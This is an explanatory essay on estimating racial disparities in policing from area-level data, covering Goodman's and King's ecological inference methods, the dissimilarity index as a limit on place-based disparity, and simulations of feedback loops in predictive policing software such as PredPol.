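Analysts who want a single estimate instead of a range have to make an assumption. In the oldest method, which Leo Goodman set out in 1953, the analyst plots each area as a point, with its Black population share on the horizontal axis and its arrest rate on the vertical axis. The analyst then fits a straight line through the points and extends it to 0% and 100% Black. The line's height at 100% is the estimated Black arrest rate, and its height at 0% is the estimated white rate.

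The method works if each group's rate is the same everywhere, because the identity can be rewritten as *y* = *q* + (*p* − *q*)*x*, which is then a straight line. The rates may also vary from area to area, as long as the variation has nothing to do with the area's racial makeup or its population. Kuriwaki and McCartan call this condition "coarsening completely at random". They also give a weaker version that allows for control variables such as income or distance from a city. With *Z* for the controls, *N* for the area's population and E for an expected value, it is

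E[(*p*, *q*) | *Z*, *x*, *N*] = E[(*p*, *q*) | *Z*]

Among areas with the same values of the controls, knowing an area's racial makeup and size should not change the rates one expects for each group there. Area data can't confirm this assumption, because nobody can observe those rates. If it is false, every method that produces a single estimate can go wrong, however many areas the analyst has.

A place-based police system is likely to violate the assumption. If it sends more patrols to heavily Black areas, officers there may arrest more people of both races, and each group's arrest rate will rise with an area's Black share. For example, suppose a city has two areas with 1,000 residents each. One is 20% Black and police arrest 5% of its residents, while the other is 80% Black and police arrest 10%. At least three quite different kinds of policing would produce these totals.

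| How officers treat residents | Rates in the mostly white area (Black, white) | Rates in the mostly Black area (Black, white) | Rates in the whole city (Black, white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike within each area | 5%, 5% | 10%, 10% | 9%, 6% |
| Black residents arrested 3.5 times as often in both areas | 11.7%, 3.3% | 11.7%, 3.3% | 11.7%, 3.3% |
| White residents arrested more often in both areas | 0%, 6.25% | 7.5%, 20% | 6%, 9% |

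Goodman's regression gives 11.7% and 3.3% in all three cases, because the area totals are identical. A reader relying on it would conclude that officers treated Black and white neighbours very differently, even if they treated them alike. In that case, the remaining gap of three percentage points would come entirely from where the officers worked, and anyone who knew the rule for placing them could calculate it.

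David Freedman and colleagues proposed the opposite assumption in 1991. Their "neighbourhood model" assumes that both groups have the same rate within each area, so here it would give 9% and 6% in every case. Anyone relying on it would clear the officers even if they arrested Black residents 3.5 times as often. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that the model also can't generally be true at two levels of aggregation at once. The example shows why, since officers who treat everyone alike within each area still produce different rates for the two groups across the city.

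The two methods can give very different estimates. Ansolabehere and Rivers applied both to Robinson's figures for race and illiteracy. The true gap was 14 percentage points, but Goodman's regression gave 25 and the neighbourhood model gave 4. For immigrants, both methods gave a gap in the wrong direction.

Ansolabehere and Rivers also worked out the likely direction of each method's errors. Goodman's regression exaggerates the gap between groups if both groups' rates rise with the minority share of the area, unless the gap is also much wider in mixed areas than elsewhere. The neighbourhood model always understates the gap if one group has the higher rate in every area. A campaigner and a police chief could therefore cite different estimates of the gap from the same area totals, and those totals would not show which estimate was closer to the truth.

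### King's method and the Wallace vote

Goodman's regression can also give impossible answers. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) describes a federal trial over Ohio's legislative districts in 1994, where an expert witness used a version of it to estimate how Black residents had voted. The witness reported that 109.63% of them had voted for the Democrat in one district in 1990, and 13 of his 23 estimates were above 100%. Nobody suspected fraud, and the US Supreme Court had already accepted the method for such cases.

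King's method combines the regression with the Duncan-Davis bounds. For each area, the identity limits the possible pairs of rates to a line, since a higher Black rate means a lower white rate. King assumes that the true pairs across all areas follow a two-dimensional bell curve, cut off at 0 and 100%. The method estimates the shape of this curve from all the areas together, then uses it to calculate which pairs on each area's line are most likely. This gives estimates for every area and for the whole population that always fall within the bounds.

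These improvements don't remove the main problem. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that the basic version of King's method makes the same assumption as Goodman's regression, that group rates don't vary with group share. King discusses ways to relax this assumption in a later chapter, and acknowledges that no method can be precisely accurate every time without individual data.

Kuriwaki and McCartan illustrate the danger with the 1968 presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. Wallace won fewer votes in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, as one would expect, but more votes in such counties in North Carolina. Extending a line through the North Carolina counties would suggest that Black voters preferred Wallace, but in an academic survey only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederacy said they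 had voted for him. His support came from white voters, and in North Carolina it was strongest among those in counties with many Black residents. The regression is misleading here because it rests on the assumption that white support doesn't vary with the Black share of a county's population.

Controls may help, but only up to a point. An analyst could make the assumption more believable by comparing counties where slavery had been equally common in 1860. But the share of a county's people who were enslaved in 1860 was so closely related to its Black share in 1968 that little variation would be left to estimate anything from. An auditor of a police map would face a similar difficulty in controlling for patrol hours. If the map had sent patrols mostly to Black areas, there would be few areas with similar patrol hours but different racial makeups to compare.

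### Errors where the truth was known

Researchers can check the methods directly in North Carolina, because the state's public voter file records each person's race and party registration. Kuriwaki and McCartan combined the records of about 5.1 million people into totals for 2,465 precincts and ran several methods on those totals alone. One was a newer method from *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki 2025), which uses controls more flexibly. The controls were education, age, income, population density and distance from a major city or university.

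| Group | Actually registered as Democrats | Goodman's regression | King's method | McCartan and Kuriwaki's method, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.8% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| White | 19.5% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 17.6% |
| Hispanic | 33.2% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 28.7% |

All the methods exaggerated the difference between Black and white voters. The true gap was 54 percentage points, but King's method estimated it at 72 and the method with controls at about 67. This was partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than those in mixed ones, and the heavily Black precincts have the most influence on the slope of the line. The Hispanic estimates were much worse. No precinct was more than 27% Hispanic, so the analyst had to extend the line far beyond the data. King's method was off by more than 50 points, although its standard error, a measure of uncertainty,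 was about one point.

Every ecological inference method tested did correctly find that Black voters were far more Democratic than white voters, and Kuriwaki and McCartan find it hard to imagine a missing control strong enough to overturn that result. An 18-point error is too small to reverse a 54-point difference, but differences in arrest rates are usually much smaller, so a similar error could reverse them.

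Their other test is closer to policing in that it involves a rare event. Anonymous ballot records from 63 congressional districts in 2020 showed that about 5.2% of people voted for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for the House of Representatives. King's method and another common one typically underestimated this figure by two to three points, roughly half of the true rate. In part of one Wisconsin district, a straight line fitted to the precinct results put the share of Joe Biden's voters who backed the Republican House candidate at 9%, when it was 16%. The same line implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had backed the Republican House candidate.

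### What an auditor can conclude from area data

Some researchers accept that a single estimate is too ambitious and try to narrow the bounds instead. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2020) allows each group's rate to rise or fall steadily with its share of the population, and tests the resulting bounds on 8,430 datasets where the truth was known. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual assumption that certain rates are equal with an assumption about which is higher, and applies this method to the gap in Covid-19 vaccination between supporters of different parties.

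Assuming the direction of any disparity within areas can narrow the range considerably. In the two-area city, the totals alone allow the Black arrest rate to be anywhere from 15 points below the white rate to 15 points above it. If an auditor assumes that officers in each area arrested Black residents at least as often as white residents, the Black rate must be 3 to 15 points higher. This would help estimate the total disparity, but it would not show whether officers discriminated within areas, because the auditor has assumed the direction of any such discrimination and the bottom of the range is the case where there was none.

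For most place-based systems, an auditor with only area data therefore can't tell whether people within an area are treated unequally. A concentration of arrests in Black districts still matters because it can show that the system burdens those districts more heavily, but it doesn't show how officers chose among the people there. A police force that publishes patrol hours and arrests for every square on its map may look transparent without disclosing how officers made those choices.

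Better evidence has to link the treatment to the person. The most direct evidence is a record of each stop or arrest with the person's race and the location, along with a reasonable count of the people who could have been stopped there. If officers don't record race, an auditor may be able to estimate it from names and addresses, though this introduces errors. Even a sample of individual records from a few areas would help, because it would show whether the rates for each group stay the same as the racial makeup changes.

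## Arithmetic: how much individual disparity a place-level rule produces

When a rule treats everyone in an area alike, as with the meters in Dupnitsa or a shop that offers same-day delivery to every address in a zip code, the disparity across the city depends only on which areas the rule selects and where each group lives. Anyone with a census table can therefore calculate it exactly, without ecological inference.

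### The gap formula

In a city with a minority group and a majority group, let *t*ᵢ be the treatment rate in area *i*, the share of the area's residents who receive the treatment. Let *a*ᵢ be the share of the city's minority residents who live in that area, and *b*ᵢ the share of the city's majority residents who live there. These shares are different from the area's racial makeup. A small area could be 80% minority and still be home to only 5% of the city's minority residents.

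Across the city, the rate for the minority is the sum of *t*ᵢ*a*ᵢ over all the areas, and the rate for the majority is the sum of *t*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

individual disparity = Σ *t*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

An area that is home to 10% of each group adds nothing to the gap, however heavily police patrol it. The gap is zero if every area has the same treatment rate, because each group's shares add up to 1. A place-level rule therefore produces a disparity only if the groups live in different places and the rule treats those places differently. It can do so without using race and without its designers knowing who lives where.

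The treatment can be a benefit. Saxena and colleagues cite a Bloomberg analysis which found that Amazon's same-day delivery disproportionately excluded minority neighbourhoods, and that income differences alone did not explain the pattern. Here *t*ᵢ is 1 where Amazon offers same-day delivery and 0 where it doesn't, and a positive gap would favour the minority.

### A city of four areas

Suppose a city has four areas with 1,000 residents each, and the minority makes up 80%, 50%, 20% and 10% of them.

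| Area | Minority residents | Majority residents | Share of city's minority (*a*) | Share of city's majority (*b*) | Difference (*a* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 41.7 points |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 31.3% | 20.8% | 10.4 points |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 12.5% | 33.3% | −20.8 points |
| 4 | 100 | 900 | 6.3% | 37.5% | −31.3 points |

The treatment here is living in an area that police patrol. If crime forecasts rank the areas in the table's order, police will start with area 1 and work down the list as far as staffing allows.

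| Areas patrolled | Minority exposed | Majority exposed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 41.7 points | 6.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 81.3% | 29.2% | 52.1 points | 2.8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 93.8% | 62.5% | 31.3 points | 1.5 |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |

Extending the patrols from area 1 to area 2 widens the gap by more than ten points but cuts the ratio by more than half. A police chief who tells the city council that the disparity has fallen and a critic who says it has grown could therefore both be right, because the chief could be using the ratio and the critic the gap.

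The majority can also be the more exposed group under this formula. If area 4 had the most crime, patrolling it alone would expose 37.5% of the majority and 6.3% of the minority. In many American cities, though, the ranking is closer to the one in the table. Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, mapped 12 years of violent crime in New York on a grid of 500-by-500-metre cells. In the 20 cells with the most crimes, a very high proportion of the people police had stopped were members of minorities.

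### The dissimilarity index as a ceiling

In this city, a rule that treats everyone in an area alike can produce a gap of at most 52.1 points. The sum is largest when *t*ᵢ is 1 wherever the difference *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The largest gap is therefore the sum of the positive differences, 41.7 + 10.4 = 52.1 points.

Because each group's shares add up to 1, the differences across all areas add up to zero, so the positive ones exactly balance the negative ones. The positive differences must then make up half of the total when every minus sign is dropped:

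largest gap = ½ Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

This is the dissimilarity index, the most common measure of residential segregation. It runs from 0, when both groups are spread across the areas in the same proportions, to 1, when they share no area. Demographers usually explain it as the share of either group who would have to move for the two groups to be spread in the same proportions. It is also the largest disparity that a uniform place-level rule can create in either direction, since reversing every choice of area gives a gap of −52.1 points.

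*FairSHAP* (2025) uses the general version of this limit in machine learning. If a function gives scores between 0 and 1, its average score can differ between two populations by no more than their total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Unified framework for measuring segregation resolves how social and geographical space jointly* (Happenhofer, Loomba and colleagues, 2026) shows that the dissimilarity index is a special case of a segregation measure based on that distance.

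A person-based system has no such ceiling. In theory, a list could name every member of the minority and nobody else, producing a gap of 100 percentage points even in a perfectly integrated city. This is an argument for scoring places, but its strength depends on how segregated the city is. A uniform place-level rule can hardly separate groups that live side by side, however biased the crime data, but it can separate groups that live far apart almost as well as a list of names could.

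### Larger areas

Merging areas can never raise the ceiling. If the city combines two areas and must treat everyone in the new area alike, any rule it can use now was also available before, since it could have given both old areas the same treatment rate. The merger only removes options, so the best remaining option can't be better than the best one before.

Merging areas may not lower the maximum gap either. Combining areas 1 and 2 leaves it at 52.1 points, because the rule that produces the largest gap already treats them alike. The maximum falls only if the merger combines an area where the minority is over-represented with one where it is under-represented. Lasso de la Vega and Volij (2025), in *The Isolation index*, use a stricter requirement that a good measure of segregation must rise whenever an area is split into two parts with different ethnic makeup. The dissimilarity index does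 not meet this requirement, because it stays the same when the combined area is split back into areas 1 and 2.

Larger areas would protect people better in some cities than in others. In *Measuring Diversity and Segregation with Convex Functions*, Chodrow (2026) blurred census maps so that each place took on the average makeup of its surroundings, then measured the remaining segregation with an index related to the dissimilarity index. Segregation dropped quickly in Washington, D.C. as the blur widened, but persisted in Atlanta and Detroit even when the blur was set to five kilometres. Washington's smaller size may account for much of the contrast. *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020* attributes nearly half of metropolitan segregation in 2020 to the separation of groups between large areas, which bigger police districts would do little to average out.

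A lower ceiling also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. The gap is 10.4 points when a force patrols only area 2, but it would be 52.1 points if the city merged areas 1 and 2 and the force patrolled the whole new area. Redrawing boundaries can therefore change the gap even when the ceiling stays the same.

### The ceiling in real cities

Black and white residents of Chicago had a dissimilarity index of 80.0 in 2020, on a scale of 0 to 100, according to WBEZ's *Chicago remains the most segregated big city in America* (2023). A rule that targets neighbourhoods could therefore cover a share of the city's Black residents up to 80 percentage points higher than the share of its white residents. The index was 90.6 in 1980, so this maximum gap has fallen slowly. Nearly half of Black Chicagoans lived in census tracts that were at least 90% Black, and a rule aimed at those tracts would reach very few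 white people.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly remains one of the most racially segregated cities in America* (2021) puts Philadelphia's index at about 70 and Nashville's at 49. In *Metropolitan Segregation* (2021), Logan and Stults calculated figures for metropolitan areas, which include suburbs, of 75.1 for Milwaukee, 59.7 for Los Angeles and 37.4 for Las Vegas, and described 60 or more as very high. Las Vegas had the lowest figure among the 50 metropolitan areas with the largest Black populations, but a place-level rule could still in theory produce a gap of 37 points there.

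Logan and Stults used census tracts, which typically have 3,000 to 5,000 residents, while PredPol's squares were about 500 feet across. Dividing a tract into smaller areas can't lower the index, so the ceiling for a map of small squares within those tracts is at least as high as these figures.

The figures also depend on the groups and boundaries chosen. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *White to Non-White Racial Dissimilarity (5-year estimate) Index for St. Louis city* is 55.1 for white residents and everyone else in the city, while Logan and Stults report 67.4 for Black and white residents of the metropolitan area. An auditor studying how a map affects Black residents would underestimate the possible gap by using an index that pools them with other minorities.

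No police force is likely to come near these limits, because it would have to patrol every area where one group is over-represented and no others. Suppose the force in the four-area city can cover only 400 people, a tenth of the population, and that any part of an area has the same makeup as the whole. The gap is largest if all the patrols go to area 1, where they would reach 320 minority residents and 80 majority residents. That is 20% of the city's minority and 3.3% of its majority, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. If the force could cover only 40 people, the largest gap would be 1.7 points.

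The ratio would still be 6 to 1 in both cases. Area 1 has four minority residents for every majority resident and the city has two for every three, so the ratio is 4 divided by ⅔, or 6, whatever the size of the budget. So when a map marks only a few squares each night, the gap will look small and the ratio may look very large. An audit should report both, along with the number of people affected.

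### Place and discretion

Everyone in area 1 lives with the patrols, but officers stop only some of them. Suppose that in a year they stop 10% of the area's minority residents, 5% of its majority residents, and nobody elsewhere. That is 80 of the city's 1,600 minority residents (5%) and 10 of its 2,400 majority residents (about 0.42%). A minority resident of the city is then 12 times as likely to be stopped as a majority resident.

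That ratio is the product of two factors. Minority residents are 6 times as likely as majority residents to live where the patrols go, and those who live there are twice as likely to be stopped as their majority neighbours. If officers had made the same 90 stops in proportion to each group's share of the area's population, they would have stopped 72 minority and 18 majority residents, and the citywide ratio would have been 6.

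A rule about the scoring unit does not by itself change either factor. If the city bans a list of people but keeps its map, the patrols still go to area 1 and the officers still choose whom to stop. If it also bans the map, a sergeant who knows where the shootings happen may send the same patrols to the same streets. A ban could still have an indirect effect, because officers who had relied on the list might stop fewer or more minority residents, depending on what they used instead.

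Two more direct changes would each roughly halve the citywide ratio of 12. It would fall to 6 if officers stopped neighbours at equal rates, and to 5.6 if they kept their habits but patrolled areas 1 and 2 equally. Both changes together would lower it to 2.8, the ratio produced by the location of the patrols alone.

The split is less tidy when the disparity is a gap in percentage points. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the stop rates for minority and majority residents of area *i*, the gap is

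Σ (*a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) = Σ *q*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) + Σ *a*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)

The first sum on the right is the gap that would exist if officers stopped everyone at the majority's local rate. The second sum is the extra gap from stopping minority residents more often than their majority neighbours. In the example, place accounts for 2.1 points of the 4.6-point gap and discretion for 2.5. But an analyst could equally start from the minority's stop rate. For the same policing, place would then account for 4.2 points and discretion for only 0.4.

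Ratios avoid this problem here because officers work in only one area. If they work in several areas and favour one group more in some than in others, the ratio can't be split exactly either. Anyone estimating the split from real police records therefore needs to state which group's rate they used as the baseline.

### Movement, crime and the benefits of patrols

These calculations assume that people stay in their own area. If residents instead spent 70% of their time there and 10% in each of the other three areas, patrols in area 1 would cover 40% of the minority's time and 15% of the majority's. The gap would shrink from 41.7 points to 25, and the ratio from 6 to 2.7. Movement could also widen the gap if minority residents of other areas often visited friends or shops in area 1 and majority residents stayed away.

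The dissimilarity index doesn't capture any of this, because it ignores which areas are next to each other. As Chodrow explains, a city whose single-group blocks alternate like the squares of a chessboard gets the same score as one split into large single-group regions. In the chessboard city, people walking to the shops will cross blocks where the other group lives, and a patrol on any block will meet members of both groups. Happenhofer and colleagues add that analysis by fixed regions can mislead when many people live close to a boundary.

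A large disparity doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. If most of the city's shootings happen in area 1, the police have a legitimate reason to be there, which may justify the unequal exposure. The shootings don't explain as well why officers stop minority residents of area 1 twice as often as their neighbours, since both groups live with the same local crime rate. That difference might partly reflect who spends more time on the street, though, or whom witnesses described.

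The formula also does not show whether the disparity helps or harms the minority. The gap of 41.7 points means that the minority gets more protection if patrols in area 1 mainly prevent robberies, but bears a greater burden if they mainly lead to fruitless searches.

A police force can choose patrol rates that expose each group equally on average. Patrolling area 2 every night and area 3 every other night would expose 37.5% of each group on average, but would leave area 1 with no patrols. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, tested a less drastic approach with crime data from Indianapolis. They penalised a forecasting model when a group's share of patrols was out of proportion to its share of the population. This could match patrols to the population, but it made the forecasts less accurate and reduced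 the amount of crime that patrols could prevent. Residents of the most dangerous areas would probably bear much of that loss, though they would also see fewer officers who could stop them.

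## Simulations of feedback between patrols and crime records

Patrol rates determine a place-based system's disparity, and they change over time, partly because of the system itself. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and the software uses those records to choose the next patrols. If this feedback loop is strong, a small disparity could grow into a large one. Researchers can't observe the same city both with and without the loop, so they have mostly studied it in simulations.

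### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that was independent of police records. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matches the city's demographic makeup, to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, both largely non-white and poor, as in places outside them.

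Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm that PredPol had published on the police records. It divides the city into squares, here 150 metres across, and estimates the rate of crime in each square at time *t* as

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum covers the past crimes recorded there, at times *t*ᵢ. Each crime raises the forecast for a while, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. θ is the number of further crimes expected from each one, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The formula does not include race, but over 2011 the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in every group.

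The algorithm produced that result by carrying the pattern in the records into its forecasts, without any feedback. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in every square the algorithm sent them to, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The forecasts for the targeted squares then climbed further and further above those for other squares. The 20% figure may be too high for many patrols. In Los Angeles, most visits to PredPol squares in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so officers can't have had much time to discover anything.

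PredPol objected that its forecasts used neither arrests nor drug offences. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included reports that had not led to an arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because the police figures can be checked against health surveys. Isaac (2018) adds in *Human in the Loop* that journalists had found emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime.

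A more important weakness is that the estimate of drug use places it where users live and relies on national patterns, so it could not reveal a street market that attracted buyers from all over the city. HRDAG answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The other third or so may well have clustered in a few places. Street markets seem unlikely to explain all of a 200-fold difference, but they may explain some of it. The simulated feedback does not depend on this estimate, because if officers record extra crime wherever the software sends them, even perfect records will become less accurate.

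### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback between patrols and crime records as draws from an urn. In the model, a police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds one ball for every crime the officer has discovered, red for A and black for B. Each day the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

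Let *n* be the number of balls and *p* the share that are red, which is also the probability that the officer goes to A. Let *d*_A and *d*_B be the probabilities that a visit to each district uncovers a crime. On any day, one of three things happens:

- With probability *p* × *d*_A, the officer goes to A and discovers a crime. District A then has *np* + 1 of the *n* + 1 records, so its share rises by (1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1).
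- With probability (1 − *p*) × *d*_B, the officer goes to B and discovers a crime. District A still has *np* records, but now out of *n* + 1, so its share falls by *p*/(*n* + 1).
- Otherwise the officer discovers nothing and the share stays the same.

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding them up gives

expected change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*d*_A − *d*_B)/(*n* + 1)

If A has the higher discovery rate, the expected change in its share is positive for every share between 0 and 1. Suppose visits uncover a crime 11% of the time in A and 10% of the time in B. District A has 52.4% of the crime (11 out of 21), so a force that wanted to match patrols to crime would send 52.4% of them there. But the expected change is still positive at 52.4%, and at 90%, because A gains records both from finding slightly more per visit and from getting more visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that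 A's share rises to 100% with probability 1.

Concentration on this scale would greatly increase the disparity between groups. Suppose 70% of the minority and 30% of the majority live in A, and everyone else lives in B. When patrols are proportional to crime, the average minority resident lives in the patrolled district on 50.95% of days and the average majority resident on 49.05%, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. When every patrol goes to A, the gap is 40 points.

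However, the proof describes what happens if the process runs forever, and a difference this small would take far too long to matter, because each new record changes the shares less as *n* grows. Starting from 50 records in each district, the average path takes about 12 million discoveries to bring A's share to 75%. A's share rises faster if the difference is larger or if old records are dropped. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate the limited period of data that PredPol learns from. This keeps *n* small, so new records still change the shares noticeably.

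"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tests an urn model, in which crimes recorded on patrol make future patrols to the same district more likely, on two districts from the Oakland data. The busiest district had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 new ones a day, and the next busiest had 379 and 2.82. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the busiest district. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model ended up sending all of them there.

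If the two districts have equal discovery rates, the expected change is zero at every value of *p*, so the share has no tendency to move towards 100% or back to 50%. It drifts at random while there are few records and settles as they accumulate. If each district starts with one record, every final share is equally likely. If the force has patrolled A more heavily and starts with 60 records there and 40 in B, A will on average keep 60% of the patrols indefinitely, although it has no more crime than B. This may describe most cities better than runaway growth does. Software that learns only from what officers discover can preserve an old bias without making it worse, because it never receives the evidence that would correct it.

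### Reports from the public

Police databases also contain crimes that residents report, and these arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. In the urn, they add red and black balls every day, whichever ball the force draws. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the rates at which residents report crime, and reports count as much as discoveries, then A's share settles at the point where it equals A's share of the new records:

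*p* = (*p* *d*_A + *r*_A) / (*p* *d*_A + (1 − *p*) *d*_B + *r*_A + *r*_B)

The table solves this for three pairs of districts, assuming that both discoveries and reports match the true amount of crime.

| Crime rates in the two districts | Share of crime in the worse district | Its share of patrols, discoveries only | Its share of patrols, discoveries and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 10% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
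| 20% and 10% | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% |
| Oakland's two busiest districts (3.69 and 2.82 a day) | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |

Reports reduce the error without removing it, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but the reduction is large. In these examples, when half the weight comes from accurate reports, the loop no longer runs away and instead exaggerates by between one and seven percentage points. The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences such as drug possession, which usually have no victim to call the police, and much less dangerous for burglary or car theft.

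But patrols can change what the public reports as well as what the police discover, and the urn model leaves this out. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per resident went with a 1.54% increase in the rate at which victims reported household thefts. Heavy policing can also reduce reporting. Another study that Isaac cites found that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

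### Correcting for where the officers went

If two districts, A and B, have equal crime and a police force sends 90% of its patrols to A, it should expect 90% of the crimes it discovers to come from A. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding discoveries in proportion to how often officers visit each district. If *p* is the share of patrols sent to A, the force keeps a crime discovered in A with probability 1 − *p* and one discovered in B with probability *p*. In this example, it would discard 90% of the discoveries made in A and 10% of those made in B.

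District A then gains a record with probability *p*(1 − *p*)*d*_A, and B with probability (1 − *p*)*p* *d*_B. Because *p*(1 − *p*) appears in both, new records arrive in the ratio *d*_A to *d*_B, wherever the patrols went. The expected change in A's share becomes

*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *p*)*d*_A − *p* *d*_B]/(*n* + 1)

This is zero when *p* equals *d*_A/(*d*_A + *d*_B). The share tends to rise below that point and fall above it, so patrols settle at 52.4% in the example with rates of 11% and 10%. Survey statisticians get the same result by weighting each observation by one divided by its chance of entering the sample, which avoids discarding any observations.

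The correction is applied to the data before they enter the software, so a police force could use it with a commercial product without access to the code. Ensign and colleagues tried this with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years of policing in Oakland. The split of patrols between two districts varied widely from run to run without the correction, but stayed around the true ratio with it, though it was still noisy.

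To use the correction, a force has to log how often officers were in each district and which crimes they discovered themselves rather than learned of from the public, since filtering public reports in the same way would overcorrect. Even then, the correction restores the ratio of discovery rates, which equals the ratio of crime rates only if officers look equally hard everywhere. If A and B have the same amount of crime but officers in A search twice as many people on each visit, the corrected system will still send two-thirds of the patrols to A, because adjusting for the number of visits can't remove the effect of officers' discretion during them.

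### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Vendors have often defended place-based systems by pointing out that they learn from victims' reports, not arrests. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested that defence with a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The survey asked whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

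The researchers simulated six years of crimes to match these figures, then deleted the ones that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining data and had it choose the 50 kilometre-wide squares with the most predicted crime on each of 189 days. They repeated the whole process 50 times. Because they had created the crimes, they could compare the chosen squares with the ones that actually had the most crime.

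Usaquén had the highest rate of victims in the city and the lowest rate of reporting, and the model gave it 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims went to the police, got 126.1%. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. A model trained on all the crimes, including unreported ones, treated the districts about equally, so the bias came from the missing reports. The simulation included no police patrols, so a place-based system can be unfair from its first day without any feedback.

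In the simulation, dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate to correct for unreported crime gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because it raised the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor. A full correction would need a separate survey for each of several hundred squares. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a more modest check, which compares each area's crime records with those of similar areas and flags areas whose records look unusual. A city can use it to decide where to investigate, but not to estimate how much crime is missing.

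The Bogotá results concern districts and do not show which ethnic group would be worse off elsewhere. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black people on Black people, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. A map based on those reports might send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods. By contrast, Isaac cites research finding that non-white victims are less likely to report crimes overall. A city would need its own survey to know which pattern applies, and few have one as detailed as Bogotá's.

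### Whether to blame the model or the data

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop on its own. PredPol's formula is based on the theory that one crime makes another nearby more likely. That may be reasonable for burglary but not for crimes that happen more or less at random. To test this, they scattered crimes uniformly at random over a grid of 1,600 squares and ran the algorithm through a 40-day cycle of policing. Hot spots appeared although the data contained none. They also tried data with 32 slightly busier squares and data modelled on real police records.

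Lum had taken nearly the opposite view years earlier, saying in Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* that nothing was wrong with PredPol's algorithm, which had learned the patterns in its data as it was supposed to. Akpinar and colleagues found much the same bias when they replaced their PredPol-like model with a simple moving average of past crimes.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* raises two good objections to the random-data experiment. Police went to the ten top-ranked squares each day, so they would have concentrated somewhere even if the model had ranked every square the same. When Chapman and colleagues switched off the feedback but kept the model, no hot spots formed.

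The urn model suggests that the argument is partly about words. When districts have equal crime rates and one starting record each, neither the data nor the formula favours any district, yet the districts can still end up with very different shares of the patrols. This happens because police send officers where the records are and then record what those officers find. A city that replaces its software but continues this practice will probably still have the feedback loop.

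### Forecasts and heat maps in Baltimore

The most extensive of these simulations compares PredPol's method with the older practice of hot-spot policing, using 207,447 crimes that police recorded in Baltimore between 2019 and 2022. It represents hot-spot policing with kernel density estimation, which smooths past crimes into a heat map without forecasting a trend. One version of the heat map uses a month of data and the other uses a year.

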